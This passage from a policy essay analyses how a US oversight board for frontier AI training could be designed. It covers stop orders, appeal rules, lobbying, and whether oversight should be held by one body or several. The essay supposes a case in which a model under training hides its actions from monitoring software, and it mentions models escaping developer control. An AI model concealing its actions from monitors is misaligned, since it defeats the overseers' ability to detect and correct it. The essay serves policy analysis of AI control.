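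The opponents would also be few. Suppose a regulator costs its industry $6 billion a year, or $1 billion for each of six developers. If one developer could cut the burden by a fifth with $100 million of lobbying, it would save $200 million and come out ahead even if the other five did nothing. Spread across the nearly 5 million worksites that OSHA covered at first, the same cost is about $1,200 each, too little for any single employer to gain by hiring a lobbyist.

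The developers know far more than a new board would. Most people who can test the most capable models now work in the private sector, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that regulators who know less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them.

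Having few opponents could also help the supporters, because six companies can disagree with each other. Developers that already pay for safety may want their rivals to pay too, as the larger textile mills did when they defended OSHA's ventilation rule.

Ball worries more about other lobbies. Lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies all have reasons to slow AI products that compete with them, and a single regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. For example, they might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer check an AI's legal advice. This seems a stronger objection to a general AI regulator than to a board with power over only a few large training runs.

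Public attention to AI helps supporters of oversight. In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Blocking a bill would therefore be politically riskier for senators. But few of those voters will have an opinion on whether a stop order should stay in force during an appeal. A pivotal senator could satisfy them by voting for a board with a sweeping mandate and slow procedures, so I would expect its oversight of private projects to be weak in much the same way as OSHA's.

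### A project the government runs

If the government built AGI itself, interest groups would matter less, as Zegart argued they did for the CIA. The agencies running the project, and perhaps the president, would oppose an independent overseer. The president could start the project by directive, as Truman started the Central Intelligence Group, and could veto a bill that let somebody else stop it.

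In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If a group like this supervised a government AGI project, the official judging the risks would also lead agencies that wanted to use the product.

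A president would accept some oversight. Moe argues that presidents want agencies they can direct, and a president might welcome a tough inspector who told him what the project's managers were hiding. He would have less use for one who could overrule him or report to Congress. I therefore expect a body with real power over the project's staff and very little over the president.

The public could do little to change that, because secrecy would hide both the procedures and the work. The public learned about the bulk collection of phone records only through Snowden's leak. A senator who blocked a stronger overseer would probably lose few votes.

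Congress does control the money. In late 2026 legislators were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress could use the same bill to cut off funds for any training run that the overseer had ordered stopped. The cutoff would help only if somebody outside the project could find out whether the run had stopped.

Any weakness in a government overseer would therefore probably come from limited access to files and from how easily the president could fire its members. Appeals would matter less, because the head of a government project who received a stop order could call the president instead of appealing.

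### A stop order under OSHA's rules

Suppose a licensed company is halfway through a six-month training run when the board's inspectors find that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the software that monitors it. The board orders the company to stop training until it can show that the monitoring works. The company appeals, arguing that the inspectors mistook a logging fault for concealment.

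If Congress had copied OSHA's rules, a good-faith appeal would suspend the order. The company has an arguable defense, so it would keep training and finish the model three months later, before any judge had heard the case.

The judge would come from a separate commission, and the first ruling might take longer than OSHRC's own figures suggest. Investigate Midwest analyzed hundreds of appeals and found that the judges' stage now takes more than two years, up from less than 18 months in 2015, even though the number of cases has fallen by more than half. If the company lost, it could ask the commissioners to review the decision. OSHRC had fewer than its three members 75 percent of the time over five years, according to a former chairman's count in Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark*. A lone commissioner could take up the case but not decide it,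 and the order would stay suspended.

The board could instead ask a federal judge to stop the run at once, as OSHA can when danger is imminent. But the board would have to prove that a half-trained model was an imminent danger, and the engineers opposing it would know the model much better than its own witnesses.

Appealing would be an easy decision for the developer. If a pause would cost it $50 million a week and the appeal cost $10 million, less than two days of delay would cover its legal fees, compared with 25 weeks for the company with the unguarded press.

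Meanwhile the technology would change. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI compared this with the research group METR's estimate of about 4.2 months for software engineering.

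If the length of task that AI models can do keeps doubling roughly every four months, it will double six times during a 24-month dispute. A company whose models could do a one-day task when the board issued its order would have models that could do a 64-day task when the judge ruled. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could do a 34-day task, and with eight months, AISI's estimate from November 2025, an eight-day task.

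These are illustrations, not forecasts. The trend could slow or speed up. Two recent models were well above it, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend. AISI's tests also become less reliable once models can complete the longest tasks, and a model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. But even at the slowest of these rates, the judge would probably be ruling on a model the company had already replaced.

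### The same order under other rules

Representative Lieu's U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a much faster appeals process. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

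| Question | OSHA's rules | Mine safety rules | Lieu's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the order stand during an appeal? | No, if the appeal is in good faith | Yes | Yes, while the Secretary reconsiders; the bill does not say whether a court may suspend it |
| Who looks at it first? | A judge from a separate commission | A judge from a separate commission | The Secretary who gave the order |
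| What if the reviewers cannot act? | A case that a lone commissioner has taken up waits, and so does the order | The judge's decision becomes final after 40 days, unless the commission has already taken up the case | The Secretary's silence counts as a refusal |

However, Lieu's bill would not cover this training run. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million the year before, and the Secretary could act only after an incident outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill, which has the quickest appeal procedure on offer, therefore might not have applied to an incident that preceded it by only a few days.

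The Secretary would also be reviewing his own order. A fairer rule would keep the order in force and give the company an independent hearing within ten days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests fixed deadlines for reviewing decisions to block a model's release. It says Congress could settle in advance whether a company may release the model under interim safeguards while it appeals. Similarly, a judge here could let the run continue if the company agreed not to release the model or use it internally.

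The judge would have to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the board is right, *D* the expected harm from each further week of training if it is right, and *S* what a week's pause costs the company. The judge should leave the order in force if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

With *S* at $50 million and only a 20 percent chance that the board is right, the order should stand if *D* is more than $200 million a week. Nobody can measure *D* precisely, but a judge who thought the model might escape its developer's control could easily put it higher.

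A wrongly ordered ten-day pause would still cost the AI company about $71 million, and if task lengths double every four months, rivals' models would be handling tasks about 6 percent longer by the end. But the AI company could save the half-trained model and resume where it stopped, whereas the company with the $300,000 ventilation system could not get its money back.

### Reasons to doubt the prediction

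Some developers are asking for a regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator that the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of release in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar plan.

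This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. The Chamber of Commerce also came to support a federal safety law in 1969, once Nixon had proposed a regulator that suited it. Companies that expect a regulator anyway have good reason to help design it. Their response to a specific provision, such as a stop order that stays in force during an appeal, would be better evidence than their general support for rules. Another test is whether they meet the dates in the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and will aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

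Public pressure after the summer's incidents is a better reason for optimism. In the bargaining example, a disaster got the supporters everything they wanted. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the public was more engaged. If Moe is right that original structures last, a bill passed soon after a serious incident would be much better than one passed two years later.

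Weak oversight bodies have also gained power over time. The SEC at first left the stock exchanges to govern themselves. Its chairman, William O. Douglas, described the government as keeping a shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. The Cato Institute presents this history as a warning that self-regulation tends to turn into federal regulation, but a supporter of AI oversight might find it encouraging.

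But the SEC's growth took four decades, and the EEOC waited eight years for the power to sue. Neither agency regulated a technology that might be beyond control before Congress acted again. Starting with a weak agency is reasonable only if people can recover from the early mistakes.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with a deliberately weak body. It would read developers' answers about who controls their AI and say whether those answers held up to scrutiny. It could not stop any work, and it would dissolve if no laboratory or fund took part within two years. Because the body would not need congressional approval, opponents would have no bill to bargain over, but they could decline to answer.

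### One overseer or several

An overseer strong enough to control AGI could also abuse that power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists ways a central coordinator could turn against the laboratories. The coordinator could spy on their capabilities under cover of safety reporting, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favor. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that some of this has already happened, since the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. People who want strong oversight also have reasons to divide it, so a divided structure does not by itself prove that somebody wanted it to fail.

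Asterisk calls for laws that still work when an unfriendly administration runs them. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let a worker who suffered retaliation go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days, so a hostile department could not stall it indefinitely. Asterisk concedes that dispersed authority can also slow a later administration with good policies.

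The Cato Institute proposes several private evaluators, each under the federal agency that already handles its field, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology. A federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or promptly review it before it took effect. Specialists might well run better tests, but the plan fits AGI badly. A model that hides its actions from its monitors is not obviously a cybersecurity or biology problem, and each evaluator could reasonably leave it to another. The institute itself warns that companies would try to choose the most lenient evaluator.

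How much dividing oversight weakens it depends on how many of the bodies have to agree. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 70 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous training run and a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

| Rule for stopping a run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.1% |
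| Any two must agree | 78% | 2.8% |
| Any one can stop it | 97% | 27% |

Opponents would ask for the top row and could accurately describe it as a safeguard against abuse. The middle row gives up very little of that protection and stops more than twice as many dangerous runs. This comparison assumes that the bodies judge independently. If one president can fire the members of all three, they may behave like a single body.

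The overseer's powers over the models probably matter more than the number of overseers. A board that can only stop a run is less useful to a would-be autocrat than one that can also copy the model or tell the developer what to build. I would let inspectors test a model on the developer's computers and forbid the board to keep a copy. This protection disappears in a government project, because the people who might abuse the model already have it.

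A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that there are structural limits on regulating frontier development because it is a global activity. Even a well-designed US board could stop an American training run but would have no power over a foreign one. Opponents would also use this limit to argue for a weaker board, saying that every pause helps a rival country.

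### Remedies and what opponents would ask for in return

The Mine Act shows that a regulator's orders can stay in force during an appeal without ruining the industry. A company that failed to get orders suspended during appeals could still ask for a higher standard of proof, orders that expire after a few weeks, or an exception for appeals made in good faith. Supporters could accept an expiry date if the board could easily renew the order. They should refuse the good-faith exception, because OSHA's good-faith exception has done little to discourage delay.

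Requiring permission before a training run would change the incentives more. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stricter regulation, attributes the Food and Drug Administration's strength to its control over whether a company can sell a drug. A developer that needed a license for each large training run would lose money whenever the board was slow, so it would want Congress to fill the board's seats and pay its staff. Opponents would then probably ask for automatic approval if the board missed a deadline, which would make delay useful to them again. Supporters also have reason to fear this design, since a president could stop a disfavored company by leaving its application undecided.

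An AGI board would need a default rule for vacancies, like the one in mine safety. The rule could keep staff orders in force, subject to the judge's review, until the board could meet. Opponents who expected a friendly president would prefer staff orders to lapse unless the board confirmed them. The two versions might differ by only a few words in the statute, and few voters would notice which one Congress had chosen.

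Supporters can also cause vacancies by accident when they require members to be experts. The Trump administration fired a mine safety commissioner in May 2026. Lawyers expected the commission to lose its quorum because members must have expert knowledge of mine safety and nobody had named replacements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). An AGI board would need experts too, and many qualified people will have worked for the companies it oversees.

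For a government project, access matters most. The privacy board could write a useful report on the phone-records program because it could read the classified files. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now decide what outside evaluators may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. They propose writing access, including to unreleased models, into the same multiyear agreements as the companies' funding, so that neither could be quietly dropped. For a government project, Congress could make the next year's money depend on the overseer certifying that it had seen what it asked for.

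Security agencies would object that foreign spies would target the overseer, and Nguyen and colleagues also think they would. They recommend deciding in advance which findings are public, which go only to the company and which are classified, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. An agency would ask for the same restrictions whether it wanted to hide a problem or was worried about spies. Congress should therefore give the overseer some way around a refusal, such as a duty to report it to the congressional intelligence committees.

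OSHA's history suggests that funding matters as much as any of this, since inspections worked but inspectors reached few workplaces. Ball notes that Congress underfunded the Commerce Department bureau that enforces limits on chip exports, even though both parties supported its work. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed an authority that would license AI companies and be funded by their fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Fees would free the regulator from annual budget fights, but they could make it depend on the companies. Credit-rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, and they lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Requiring every developer to pay a fixed fee into a common fund would be safer than letting each company negotiate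 its own. For a government project, Congress could reserve a share of the budget for the overseer, such as 1 percent of a $20 billion project, or $200 million.

Opponents would bargain over every one of these remedies, because each is a choice about the agency's structure. If supporters added a rule that kept stop orders in force, a pivotal senator unwilling to accept a stronger agency would want something in return, perhaps a narrower definition of which training runs count. Some of the remedies would therefore only move the weakness to another part of the statute.

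The remedies that require the smallest concessions are those that give opponents something they sincerely want. A company that fears an unfair regulator would gain from an independent judge and a decision within ten days, and supporters would lose little by agreeing. Since Anthropic's forced suspension in June 2026, developers also have reason to fear a hostile president, and they might accept a strong board if the same statute limited what the rest of the government could do to them. If a company refused a fast, fair hearing and held out for the automatic suspension, that would be good evidence that it wanted the delay.
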